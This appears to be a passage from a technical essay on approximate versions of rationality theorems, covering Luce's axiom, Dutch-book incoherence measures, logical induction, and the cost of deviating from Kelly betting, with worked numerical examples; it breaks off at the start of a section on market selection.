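
Economists disagree about how much this matters in general. John Hey argued that expected utility with suitable noise explains the experiments better and more simply than more complex theories of preference. Ryan reports that data from Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden firmly reject common consequence independence, and with it the combination of expected utility and Fechner noise. He notes that this doesn't show which of the two is wrong. His two separate axioms could help, since an experimenter can test stochastic symmetry alone, even on pooled data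 from people with different tastes. If stochastic symmetry holds where common consequence independence fails, then expected utility is the wrong assumption.

Luce's axiom has a separate problem with similar options. Suppose a traveller picks Rome and Paris equally often, and a travel agent adds a second trip to Paris that differs only in the airline. Luce's axiom requires the traveller to pick each of the three trips a third of the time. The traveller would more naturally pick Rome half the time and each Paris trip a quarter of the time. The log odds between Rome and the first Paris trip then change by ln 2, or 0.69, so the approximate version of Luce's theorem allows an error of a factor of eight. Random utility models can describe this traveller if the random terms for the two Paris trips are correlated.

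A good fit can also be uninformative. At β = 0, the Boltzmann model gives every choice from n options a likelihood of 1/n, so no record of choices can rule it out. And if the agent faces only one menu, some utility function fits any probabilities above zero perfectly, because we can set each option's utility to the logarithm of its probability. For example, when a language model answers "A" or "B", its final step converts a score for each possible token into a probability. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that this step is exactly a Boltzmann rule, with the scores as utilities and the sampling temperature setting the noise. This is true of any model that samples its answers this way, whatever it prefers. The fit becomes informative only when the same utilities predict choices across different menus and lotteries.

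*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner 2026) uses a parameter equivalent to β to measure how closely an agent's choices conform to expected utility, calculated from the agent's own beliefs. The choice probabilities depend only on the product of this parameter and the differences in utility, so halving every difference and doubling β leaves them unchanged. Helzner therefore fixes the utility scale at both ends. In his simulations, he could then estimate β accurately but could not determine the agent's beliefs and utilities, because different combinations of them predicted nearly the same choices. Replacing some of the choices with gambles at known odds narrowed the estimates of the utilities by less than 1%. An agent's choices can therefore fit Boltzmann rationality well without showing which outcomes it values most.

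## Agents that can be exploited only a little

Besides the earlier conditions on an agent's own preferences and choices, we can require that nobody can find a set of bets that the agent will accept and is certain to lose money on overall. Bruno de Finetti proved that an agent meets this condition exactly when its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. In the approximate version, if the most that an agent can be made to lose for certain is ε, its beliefs are exactly ε away from the nearest beliefs that obey those laws, provided that the limit we set on stakes matches the way we measure distance.

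De Finetti treated degrees of belief as prices. An agent that gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.53 will pay 53p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, and will sell one for the same price. Suppose the same agent gives "no rain" a probability of 0.50. A bookmaker can then sell it a ticket on each outcome for a total of £1.03. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the agent loses 3p whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and de Finetti called beliefs coherent if they allow no Dutch book. An agent with incoherent beliefs still loses nothing if it never bets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, some versions of the argument also assume that the agent will actually accept the bets.

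### Why the stakes need a limit

If the tickets pay £1,000 instead of £1, the agent loses £30, although its beliefs haven't changed. Without a limit on stakes, a bookmaker can make any incoherent agent lose any amount, so only a coherent agent would satisfy "loses at most ε".

*Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) therefore divides the certain loss by the size of the bets, and chooses the bets that maximise this ratio. It considers three ways to measure the size of one bet and two ways to combine the sizes of several bets. For the agent with beliefs of 0.53 and 0.50, the six resulting measures are as follows.

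| Size of one bet | Sizes added together | Largest size only |
|---|---|---|
| What the ticket pays | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| The most the agent can lose on it | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| The most the bookmaker can lose on it | 3.1% | 6.0% |

An approximate theorem needs a measure that shrinks as the error shrinks, and only the measure in the first row always does. Suppose an agent pays £1.01 for a ticket that is certain to pay £1. It is certain to lose 1p, which is also the most it can lose, so the second row gives a rate of 100%. The rate would still be 100% at a price of £2, but would drop to zero at exactly £1. The first row gives 1% at £1.01.

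From here on, each ticket pays at most £1, and ε is the agent's greatest certain loss under that limit. In the rain example, ε is 0.03. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) instead limits the tickets' maximum payouts to £1 in total, which halves the figure to 0.015. The choice of limit matters more when there are many beliefs. Suppose exactly one of 100 towns will host a conference, and an agent gives each town a 1.1% chance. If it buys a £1 ticket on every town, it pays £1.10 and gets back £1, so it loses 10p. If the maximum payouts can total only £1, each ticket pays 1p and the agent loses 0.1p. The loss is larger under the first limit because all the small errors add up, whereas the loss under the second reflects only the largest error.

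Looking only for small sets of contradictory beliefs can also miss most of the loss, so we have to examine all of the agent's beliefs together. Suppose an agent gives "rain with wind" a probability of 0.51, "rain without wind" 0.50, and "rain" 0.80. The first two can't both happen, but their probabilities add up to 1.01, so an agent who buys a £1 ticket on each at those prices loses at least 1p. Every other pair of its beliefs is coherent. But a bookmaker who sells the agent those two tickets and buys a £1 ticket on rain from it for 80p makes 21p for certain, because the payouts cancel. Using an example of this kind, De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, prove that no measure can meet three conditions at once: being zero only for coherent beliefs, changing continuously with the probabilities, and ignoring beliefs that belong to no minimal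 contradiction.

### The greatest certain loss equals the distance to coherence

Let p₁, …, pₙ be the agent's beliefs and q₁, …, qₙ any coherent beliefs about the same events. The bookmaker chooses a stake bᵢ between −1 and 1 for each event, buying tickets from the agent when bᵢ is positive and selling when it is negative. If the probabilities were really q, the bookmaker's average profit would be

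b₁(q₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(qₙ − pₙ).

The bookmaker's guaranteed profit is the lowest value of this sum over all coherent q, since the least favourable q puts all its weight on the least favourable outcome. The bookmaker wants the stakes that make this lowest value as high as possible. By the minimax theorem, the result is the same if we first let the bookmaker choose the best stakes for each q and then take the least favourable q. For a given q, the best stake is 1 on every ticket that the agent underprices and −1 on every ticket that it overprices, which yields the sum of the gaps |pᵢ − qᵢ|. Therefore

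greatest certain loss = smallest possible value of |p₁ − q₁| + … + |pₙ − qₙ|.

In the rain example, moving the first belief from 0.53 to 0.50 makes the pair coherent, and so does moving the second from 0.50 to 0.47. The total change is 0.03 in both cases, equal to the 3p loss.

*Bounded arbitrage and nearly rational behavior* (Nascimento, 2023) proves a more general version that also covers infinitely many states. Its theorem compares sets of probability distributions, so it doesn't directly apply to beliefs that add up to 1.03, but Nascimento cites an earlier finite theorem that does. De Bona and Finger (2015) also proved the identity for finite sets of beliefs.

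This approximate selection theorem is hard to improve on. An agent is within ε of coherence if and only if nobody can exploit it by more than ε. The constant is exactly 1 however many beliefs the agent has, whereas the bounds for lotteries in Sections 2 and 3 grow with the number of prizes.

### What an agent gains by becoming less incoherent

De Bona and the philosopher Julia Staffel use this identity to explain why coherence is worth approximating, even for people who will never achieve it. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) notes that when an agent moves closer to coherence on this measure, its greatest certain loss falls by the same amount.

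*Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel, 2017) shows that becoming less incoherent can also make beliefs more accurate. A common measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared gaps between each belief and the truth, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the rain agent moves from 0.53 and 0.50 to the nearest coherent pair on this measure, 0.515 and 0.485, its inaccuracy falls by 0.00045 whether or not it rains. Moving only part of the way also reduces inaccuracy in both cases.

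But the direction of the change matters. If the agent moves to 0.10 and 0.90, it becomes perfectly coherent, but if it rains, the agent's inaccuracy rises from 0.47 to 1.62. Andrews and Sarkar give the more extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. These beliefs are coherent, so nobody can guarantee a profit by betting against the forecaster, but anyone who knows a little about shares can expect to make one.

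An agent can also lose money because of how it plans to update its probabilities. In an example from De Bona and Staffel, recast here with trains, a traveller gives a probability of 0.4 to rain and a late train, 0.4 to rain and a punctual train, and 0.2 to no rain. On learning that it is raining, the traveller should give a late train a probability of 0.5 but plans to give it only 0.4. A bookmaker who knows this sells the traveller two tickets: one for 40p that pays £1 if it rains and the train is late, and one for 8p that pays 40p if it stays dry. If it stays dry, the traveller gets back 40p of the 48p paid and loses 8p. If it rains, the bookmaker pays the traveller 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if the train is late. The two late-train tickets cancel, so the traveller again loses 8p.

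*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) bounds such losses. Suppose an agent's current forecast and the forecast it expects to hold after updating differ by ε on the event where the two differ most. Under the paper's betting rules, which limit the agent's liability, the most the agent can be made to lose for certain is a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of its starting wealth.

For agents that start out incoherent, De Bona and Staffel propose choosing the updating plan that adds least to the possible loss. Babic objects that comparing incoherent agents this way relies too much on luck, because the same updating rule can leave an agent more or less coherent depending on the evidence it receives. I think this is a fair objection to ranking agents by their incoherence at one moment, but it doesn't affect the identity between loss and distance, which holds at every moment.

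### Choice probabilities and mixtures of maximisers

Nascimento applies the same duality to agents that choose differently on different occasions. Such an agent fits a random utility model if its choice probabilities match those of someone who, before each choice, draws a ranking of all the options from a fixed probability distribution and then takes the highest-ranked option on the menu.

Take an example that Nascimento borrows from Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter, with towns as the options. A traveller chooses between Rome, Paris, Madrid and Oslo. From any two towns, or from all four, the traveller picks each equally often. From any three, the traveller picks the one that comes earliest in the list 40% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. We can test for a random utility model by paying the traveller £1 for each of four choices:

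- Rome from Rome, Paris and Madrid
- Rome from Rome, Paris and Oslo
- Paris from Rome and Paris
- anything but Rome from all four towns.

Someone who follows a fixed ranking can collect at most £2. If they rank Paris above Rome, they can collect only the last two payments. If they rank Rome above Paris, they miss the third, and they can collect both of the first two only by ranking Rome above every other town, which means missing the fourth. Drawing a ranking at random can't raise the average above £2. But the traveller collects an average of 0.40 + 0.40 + 0.50 + 0.75 = £2.05, so no random utility model fits the traveller's choices exactly.

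The extra 5p measures how badly the models fail. Consider every scheme that attaches a payment between £0 and £1 to each possible choice from each menu. Nascimento proves that if no scheme pays the agent more than ε/2 above what the best ranking would collect, then some random utility model reproduces the agent's choice probabilities with a total error of at most ε, added up over all menus. The converse also holds. (McFadden and Richter had proved the exact version, with ε = 0.)

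For this traveller, the 5p means that ε is at least 0.1. A traveller who chose uniformly from every menu would fit a random utility model, but the total error would be 8/15, or about 0.53. Nascimento finds a mixture of 14 rankings that matches every probability on the menus of two and three. It differs from the traveller only on the menu of four, where the probability is 30% for Rome and 20% for Oslo. Its total error is 0.1, which equals the lower bound, so no random utility model can do better.

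A random utility model needn't describe one agent with one goal. Someone who picks at random from every menu fits such a model perfectly, because an equal mixture of all 24 rankings of the four towns gives the same probabilities. A couple with opposite tastes who take turns choosing also fits one perfectly. On this measure, an agent with no preferences is as close to maximising utility as one that always follows a single ranking.

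Conversely, an agent can be very consistent and still fit badly. Suppose two menus both include Rome and Paris, and the agent always picks Rome from one and Paris from the other. If we pay £1 for each of these choices, the agent collects £2, while an agent with a fixed ranking would collect at most £1. So ε is at least 2, the largest error possible on a single menu.

The rankings in the model also don't have to come from expected utilities. The suspense-loving traveller from Section 2 ranks all lotteries consistently, so a "mixture" containing only that ranking fits exactly. Theorem 1 bounds the gap between this traveller and expected utility, but that gap doesn't affect ε here.

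### Small losses that add up

The value of ε limits only what an agent can lose on one set of bets. If the agent never changes its beliefs, a bookmaker can offer it the same bets every day, and its total loss has no limit. An agent that loses 3p a day has lost £30 after 1,000 days. If it puts all its wealth into the two rain tickets each time, it keeps 1/1.03 of its wealth per round and loses half within 24 rounds.

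The same applies to preferences. The traveller in Section 4, whose swap prices were inconsistent by £6, loses £6 on every cycle of swaps from Oslo to Paris to Rome and back. Halving the mismatch halves the loss per cycle, but a patient trader can repeat the cycle twice as many times. An agent that remembers its trades could stop after the first loss, but the theorems here don't assume that it will.

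A limit on the total loss is therefore a much stronger condition. If an agent can never lose more than £10 in total, a bookmaker with £1 tickets can take 3p from it at most 333 times. To stay within the limit, the agent must eventually correct any error that bookmakers can keep exploiting. Logical induction uses a condition of this kind.

### Logical induction

De Finetti's condition is too strict for beliefs about mathematics. A particular digit of pi is either 7 or not, so a coherent agent must give "it is 7" a probability of 0 or 1. Someone who hasn't computed the digit would more sensibly say 10%, but then ε is at least 0.1, because it is calculated as though a bookmaker already knew the answer. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues more generally that an agent with limited computing power can't be expected to follow the laws of probability,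 because they require equal probabilities for logically equivalent statements, and recognising the equivalence takes computation. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, suggest using their rates of incoherence as a guide to this kind of uncertainty.

Logical induction instead limits the computing power of the traders trying to exploit the agent. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Each day the agent prices every share at its current probability for the statement, and anyone can buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly proves theorems. Roughly, the agent is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited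 profits over time while risking only a limited amount. This condition covers only traders whose strategies run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Kwa named this result as the closest he knew to an approximate VNM theorem. It allows a trader to exploit the agent for some profit, but each trader's profit must have a limit. *Logical Induction* (2016) derives many properties from this one condition, and we can see why several of them hold by imagining a trader who would profit if they didn't.

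The prices of a statement and its negation must add up to $1 in the limit. If they added up to $1.03 or more on infinitely many days, a trader could sell one share of each on those days and make at least 3 cents each time, at no risk.

The price of each statement must converge. If it swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader who bought at 40 and sold at 60 would make 20 cents per swing.

The agent must also learn to predict theorems before anyone proves them. Suppose a computer program outputs an even number for every input, but confirming this takes longer as the inputs grow. For each input, the agent prices the statement that the output is even. If it kept pricing new statements at 90 cents, a trader could buy them and make 10 cents on each once its proof arrived. The trader would limit the risk by waiting for one proof before buying the next share. The agent must therefore price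 each new statement close to $1, even when its proof is a long way off. Garrabrant and colleagues call this outpacing the deductive process, and add that logical inductors come to strongly trust their own reasoning.

These are all properties of the limit. We can't use them to work out how incoherent the agent is after a day or a million days, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a finite time. If we replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor. So ε doesn't have to fall below 0.03 by any particular date, and we can't show from a finite record of prices that an agent fails the condition. *ARCHES* likewise notes that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation an agent needs for particular tasks. Kwa's other conjectures require a stated distance or rate, which this condition alone can't provide.

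Logical induction also concerns beliefs rather than preferences. The prices show only how likely the agent thinks each statement is, so two agents with the same prices could have opposite goals, or no goals. *Logical Induction* presents the framework as a first step towards models of rational behaviour for agents that must reason about themselves with limited powers of deduction.

### From beliefs to decisions

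*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of decisions for agents of this kind. The agent faces a series of decisions and receives a reward after each. Hypotheses that predict high rewards take the place of traders. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that yield the rewards they predict.

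Suppose a commuter can drive or take the train each morning, and scores every journey out of 10. According to one hypothesis, the train scores 8 on dry days. The commuter has to keep testing this, though the tests can become rarer as the record grows. If the hypothesis is right and driving scores only 6, the commuter must eventually stop driving on dry days, except for occasional experiments. If the train scores 4, the hypothesis is wrong and the commuter can ignore it, apart from the continuing tests.

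The commuter only needs to notice which advice has worked well, not work out all the logical consequences of what they know. This matters most when the environment contains predictions of the agent, as in a game against other reasoning agents. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that in such cases, assuming the agent knows every logical truth, including what it will do itself, leads to contradictions.

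They prove a folk theorem about the strategies that agents meeting their condition can converge to in games against each other. Folk theorems typically show that many outcomes are possible, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure alone. Two agents can therefore both be rational in this sense and still settle into very different behaviour depending on their history.

The theory takes the rewards as given and is about how well an agent pursues them, whereas the VNM theorem derives a utility function from the agent's choices. To apply the theory to an animal or a company, we would first have to know what counts as a reward for it.

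## What a bettor loses by deviating from Kelly

Kwa's Kelly conjecture is true for repeated independent bets. A bettor who keeps deviating from Kelly by at least ε almost surely falls behind a Kelly bettor, and the gap in log wealth grows by at least ε²/2 per round on average. This holds only if the deviation doesn't fade and ε measures differences in payoffs, which are not always the same as differences in stakes. Because ε is squared, small deviations cost the bettor very little and take many rounds to show.

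### The loss in each round

Suppose that each round has several possible outcomes and exactly one of them happens, as in a horse race. Outcome i has probability pᵢ, and each £1 staked on it returns oᵢ pounds if it happens. A bettor spreads all their wealth over the outcomes, with a share bᵢ on each. If outcome i happens, the bettor's wealth multiplies by bᵢoᵢ, so the growth rate is

p₁ ln(b₁o₁) + … + pₙ ln(bₙoₙ).

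Now compare this bettor with one whose shares equal the probabilities. The odds cancel, and the second bettor grows faster by

D(p‖b) = p₁ ln(p₁/b₁) + … + pₙ ln(pₙ/bₙ).

This is the relative entropy, which is positive unless b equals p. The Kelly stakes therefore equal the probabilities, whatever the odds, as Breiman (1961) found in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*. Algoet and Cover (1988) conclude in *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* that the gambler should ignore the odds.

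Section 1's bet, with a 60% chance of winning at even odds, fits this description even though the Kelly bettor stakes only 20% of their wealth. Keeping £1 is equivalent to betting 50p on each side at even odds, so staking 20% on a win and keeping 80% is equivalent to betting 60% on a win and 40% on a loss.

Let ε be the summed difference |p₁ − b₁| + … + |pₙ − bₙ|. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about relative entropy, gives the rate that Kwa asked for:

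D(p‖b) ≥ ε²/2.

To prove it, start with two outcomes, with probabilities p and 1 − p and stakes b and 1 − b, so that ε = 2|p − b|. The derivative of D(p‖b) − ε²/2 with respect to b is

(b − p) × (1/(b(1 − b)) − 4).

Since b(1 − b) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. As b increases, the difference therefore falls until b reaches p, where it is zero, and then rises. If there are more than two outcomes, we can merge them into two groups: those on which the bettor stakes too much, and the rest. Merging leaves ε unchanged and cannot increase the relative entropy, so the inequality still holds.

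If the rounds are independent and the bettor never changes b, the log of the wealth ratio is a sum of independent terms, each with mean D(p‖b). By the strong law of large numbers, the average of these terms converges to D(p‖b) with probability 1. This proves the conjecture for fixed stakes, with f(ε) = ε²/2.

In the example, a bettor who stakes 30% has effectively put 65% on a win and 35% on a loss, so ε is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. The growth rate falls from 0.0201 to 0.0147, a loss of 0.0054, which is just above the lower bound of 0.005.

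The loss can also be far above the floor. Suppose a bettor puts nothing on an outcome with a 1% chance and spreads that 1% over the others in proportion. Then ε is only 0.02, but the bettor loses everything the first time the neglected outcome happens. An upper limit on the loss has to take account of how small the stakes are. Because ln x is at most x − 1,

D(p‖b) ≤ (p₁ − b₁)²/b₁ + … + (pₙ − bₙ)²/bₙ.

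For the 30% bettor this gives 0.011. So stakes near Kelly's guarantee that the loss is small, provided that no stake is tiny compared with its deviation from Kelly's.

### How long the lead takes to appear

After 1,000 rounds, the Kelly bettor is typically about 220 times as rich as the 30% bettor. But the 30% bettor gains more in every round they win, and is ahead overall whenever they have won more than about 62.5% of the rounds. The chance of being ahead is 60% after one round, about 30% after 100 rounds and about 5% after 1,000.

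The mean lead reaches two standard deviations only after about 1,500 rounds. A simple rule gives nearly the same answer. For small deviations from Kelly, the variance of the log wealth ratio grows about twice as fast as its mean. If the loss per round is r, the mean lead after n rounds is nr and its standard deviation is about √(2nr), so the mean reaches two standard deviations when n is about 8/r.

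By this rule, a Kelly bettor who stakes 20% needs about 150,000 rounds, or over 400 years at one bet a day, to be reliably ahead of a bettor who stakes 21%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reports similar delays in risky settings such as business ventures and undiversified speculative investments, but finds that the Kelly strategy can "virtually dominate" after a moderate number of plays when risk is low.

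### From growth back to stakes

We can also use Pinsker's inequality to infer a bettor's stakes from their growth. Rearranging it gives

ε ≤ √(2r),

where r is now the shortfall in growth rate. If a bettor grows within 0.001 a round of the Kelly rate, then ε is at most 0.045. In the example, this places the stake between 15.5% and 24.5%. The true range is 15.6% to 24.4%, so there is little left to gain from a sharper inequality.

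Because of the square root, selection for growth constrains stakes only weakly. To halve the range of stakes that survive, a selection process must tolerate only a quarter as much lost growth, and it needs about four times as many rounds to distinguish the surviving stakes from the others.

### Deviations that fade

Breiman also covers bettors whose deviation from Kelly varies from round to round, even in response to earlier results. He adds up the expected growth that the bettor gives up in each round compared with Kelly. If this sum is infinite and the bettor never risks losing everything in a single round, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the other bettor's almost surely tends to infinity. If the sum is finite, the ratio settles at a finite value.

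A bettor who stakes 20% plus 10%/t in round t, so 30% in the first round and 25% in the second, never stakes exactly the Kelly fraction of 20%. But the squared deviations have a finite sum, and the expected loss in log wealth over all rounds is only 0.0088, or less than 1% of wealth. Luck in the first few rounds matters much more, so this bettor may well end up permanently ahead of the Kelly bettor. Breiman's formula for the time to reach a distant target implies that this bettor needs, on average, less than half a round more than the Kelly bettor.

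A bettor who has to learn the probabilities does worse. Suppose that, after w wins in t rounds, the bettor acts as if the chance of winning were (w + 1)/(t + 2). This estimate starts at one half, so the bettor stakes nothing in the first round, and it converges to the true chance, 0.6. But its error shrinks roughly as 1/√t, so the squared errors shrink roughly as 1/t, and their sum is infinite. After 1,000 rounds with exactly 600 wins, the Kelly bettor is 26 times as rich as the learner. After a million rounds with 600,000 wins, the factor is about 810. This factor grows without limit, but the learner's average growth rate still converges to the Kelly rate.

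For stakes fixed in advance, a theorem by the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani explains why the squared deviations decide the matter. The wealth ratio between a bettor and the Kelly bettor is also a likelihood ratio. It equals the probability that the bettor's stakes would assign to the observed outcomes, divided by their true probability. If the squared deviations have a finite sum, even an infinite record of outcomes can't show with certainty which set of probabilities is correct, and the wealth ratio stays above zero. If the sum is infinite, the record settles the question and the ratio goes to zero. (The finite case assumes that the bettor always stakes something on every possible outcome.)

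Kwa's condition that the difference be at least ε is therefore sufficient if it holds in every round. If it holds only in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, the sum is still infinite, but a bettor who stakes 30% in those rounds expects to lose 0.038 in log wealth over a million rounds. The bettor loses at a steady rate only by deviating in a steady share of rounds.

### Different stakes with the same payoffs

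Suppose the bookmaker in the example also takes even-odds bets on a loss. One bettor stakes 20% on a win and keeps 80% in cash. Another stakes 60% on a win and 40% on a loss, and keeps no cash. Their allocations differ by 0.4 on a win, 0.4 on a loss and 0.8 in cash, a total of 1.6. But both bettors multiply their wealth by 1.2 after a win and by 0.8 after a loss, so if they start with equal wealth, they will always be equally rich.

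The same thing happens to an investor who can choose between two funds that hold the same shares. Breiman proves that, in each outcome, all growth-maximising stakes have the same payoff, even when the stakes are not unique. So the conjecture needs to define "different" by comparing payoffs. If two funds are almost identical, swapping one for the other changes the stakes a lot but barely changes the growth rate, so no single f(ε) based on stakes can work for all markets.

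We can define ε by payoffs instead. Let R be the bettor's return in a round divided by the Kelly bettor's return, and let

ε = average of |R − 1|.

For exclusive outcomes, R is bᵢ/pᵢ, and this ε is the same as before. The floor of ε²/2 holds for any market because the average of R is never more than 1, a fact that Algoet and Cover use throughout their paper. Otherwise the Kelly bettor, who already maximises expected log wealth, could increase it by moving a little money into the other bettor's portfolio. The products pR therefore add up to at most 1. If we assign whatever is missing to an extra outcome that never happens, pR is a probability distribution, the growth loss is the relative entropy between p and pR, and Pinsker's inequality applies as before.

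### When rounds are not independent

Algoet and Cover allow share prices and racing results to depend on the past in any way, and assume that the Kelly bettor knows the correct probabilities given everything that has happened so far. They prove that no strategy can keep exceeding the Kelly bettor's wealth by a factor that grows exponentially. If a rival starts with the same wealth as the Kelly bettor, the chance that the rival is ever λ times as rich is at most 1/λ, or 10% for a tenfold lead.

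Both results follow from the fact about R. If R averages at most 1 whatever happened in earlier rounds, then the expected ratio of the rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's can't rise above its starting value of 1. For the 30% bettor, the expected ratio is exactly 1 after any number of rounds, even though the ratio almost surely goes to zero, because a few extraordinarily lucky runs keep the average up.

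Algoet and Cover's theorem does not give a rate of loss, because it also covers rivals who are identical to the Kelly bettor. But we can derive one in a few lines if ε, calculated from what is known at the start of each round, never falls below a fixed value. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of √R is at most √(1 − ε²/4), which is less than exp(−ε²/8). Multiplying over n rounds bounds the average square root of the wealth ratio, and so

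chance that the rival is level or ahead after n rounds ≤ exp(−nε²/8).

This is a finite version of the conjecture, and it doesn't need independent rounds. With ε = 0.1, the chance is below 5% after 2,400 rounds. The same bound on √R implies that the rival almost surely falls behind at a rate of at least ε²/4 in the long run. That is half the floor for independent rounds, but still proportional to ε².

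### Betting a fraction of Kelly

Many gamblers and investors deliberately stake less than Kelly, usually a fixed fraction c of the Kelly stake. If the edge in each round is small, they keep a share of about

c(2 − c)

of the maximum growth rate. Half Kelly, with c = 0.5, keeps 75% of the growth and halves the size of each gain or loss.

The formula is exact for a market with continuous trading, such as the one in Sharma (2026), in *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality*. Let θ measure how much expected return the market offers for each unit of risk, and let z be the amount of risk the investor takes on. Growth above the risk-free interest rate is then

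zθ − z²/2.

The first term is the expected return, and the second is the growth lost to volatility. The maximum is θ²/2, at z = θ. An investor who sets z = cθ gets (c − c²/2)θ², which is c(2 − c) times the maximum. The formula is also a good approximation for the 60% bet.

| Stake | c | Growth rate | Share of maximum growth | c(2 − c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.0150 | 75% | 75% |
| 20% | 1 | 0.0201 | 100% | 100% |
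| 30% | 1.5 | 0.0147 | 73% | 75% |
| 40% | 2 | −0.0024 | −12% | 0% |

A bettor who stakes half the Kelly amount loses about as much growth as one who stakes one and a half times the Kelly amount, but the larger stake has three times the volatility of the smaller. Above a stake of about 39%, the growth rate is negative, and the bettor's wealth almost surely goes to zero even though every bet is in their favour. Breiman credits Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with noticing this threshold.

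A bettor can also deviate from Kelly by mistake. Someone who thinks the chance of winning is 65% will stake 30% and expect to outgrow the 20% bettor by 0.0053 a round, but will actually fall behind by 0.0054. Sharma proves the same for continuous trading, where the growth loss equals the relative entropy between the true probabilities and those for which the investor's portfolio would be optimal. An investor who believes the second set of probabilities expects to outgrow the truly optimal portfolio by the relative entropy taken in the opposite direction. An observer can't tell from the stakes alone whether a bettor is overconfident or enjoys risk.

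Even in a long record, it can be hard to see what a bettor loses by staking less than Kelly. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) reports a simulation of 700 successive bets, repeated 1,000 times with a starting wealth of 1,000. Each bet had between a 19% and a 57% chance of winning and returned an average of £1.14 for every £1 staked.

| | Kelly | Half Kelly |
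|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Mean final wealth | 48,135 | 13,069 |
| Lowest final wealth | 18 | 145 |
| Runs that ended above 1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs that ended above 100,000 | 166 | 1 |

The medians correspond to log gains of 2.85 for full Kelly and 2.08 for half Kelly, so half Kelly achieved 73% of the Kelly growth, close to the 75% given by the formula. The difference is about 0.001 in log growth per bet, so by the 8/r rule full Kelly would need about 8,000 bets to be reliably ahead. Over 700 bets, half Kelly was more likely to make a profit, and its worst run lost 85.5% of the starting wealth, compared with 98% for full Kelly.

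### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson spent decades arguing against the Kelly rule as advice. In Samuelson (1971), *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, he attacks the belief that maximising expected log wealth at each stage will approximately maximise any investor's expected utility, as long as there are enough stages. (The geometric mean of the returns is highest when the expected log is.)

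He is right that a longer horizon doesn't help. Take a cautious bettor whose utility is −1/wealth. A round multiplies the expected value of 1/wealth by the average of 1/return, and for the Kelly stake in the 60% bet this is

0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8 = 1.

The bettor is therefore indifferent between Kelly betting and not betting at all, however many rounds there are. Their best stake is about 10.1%, close to half Kelly. They would consider 100 rounds at that stake as good as multiplying their wealth by 2.8 for certain, and its advantage over Kelly grows with the number of rounds.

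The Kelly bettor nevertheless ends up richer than this bettor with probability 1. At any finite horizon there is a small chance of a very bad run, and −1/wealth weights such runs so heavily that they cancel the benefit of all the good ones. As the horizon grows, bad runs become rarer but can also become worse.

The rule of choosing whatever will more probably leave one better off ignores how much better off one is, and it can lead to cycles. *Risk and Uncertainty*, an earlier paper of Samuelson's, considers the rule as an axiom and finds it only superficially attractive. To see how a cycle arises, suppose a fair draw with three outcomes decides the payments from three bets. For the three outcomes in that order, bet A pays £1, £2 and £3, bet B pays £2, £3 and £1, and bet C pays £3, £1 and £2. B beats A in two of the three outcomes, C beats B in two, and A beats C in two. Whether the rule favours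 Kelly also depends on the number of rounds, because in a single round of the 60% bet it favours the 30% stake over the 20% one.

The Kelly rule does suit some finite goals. Suppose a bettor has n rounds to reach a target and cares only about the chance of success. Kelly is not the best strategy for the 60% bet, but Breiman proves that, for repeated even-odds bets with a favourable coin, the gap between the Kelly bettor's chance of success and the best possible chance shrinks to zero as n grows, whatever the target.

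Ziemba accepts Samuelson's points as theoretically correct but defends the Kelly rule as a practical tool for long series of favourable bets. He also cites Harry Markowitz's observation that, with probability 1, the investor with the higher expected log return eventually gets ahead and stays ahead for ever, although this need not matter to an investor with a finite life and bills to pay.

The growth-loss theorem still holds, because it is about money rather than utility. The cautious bettor satisfies the VNM axioms exactly, is about 0.1 away from Kelly, and falls behind a Kelly bettor by 0.005 in log wealth per round because they maximise their own utility rather than the growth of their wealth. A selection process will remove them only if it favours wealthier bettors and runs for long enough.

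## When wealth selects Kelly bettors and when it does not

A market removes traders who keep falling behind a Kelly bettor if everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth. If traders choose how much to save, survival usually depends on how accurate their beliefs are and how patient they are, and some traders who never bet like Kelly bettors survive indefinitely. Evolution favours Kelly-like strategies when a whole population faces the same risks. Most AI training averages rewards across episodes, which instead favours strategies that maximise expected return.

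### Wealth shares as Bayesian weights

In Section 7 a bookmaker set the odds, but in a market the traders set them. Suppose Ann and Ben bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In each round they divide all their wealth between heads and tails, then split the whole pot in proportion to what each staked on the winning side. Ann puts 60% of her wealth on heads and Ben puts 80% of his.

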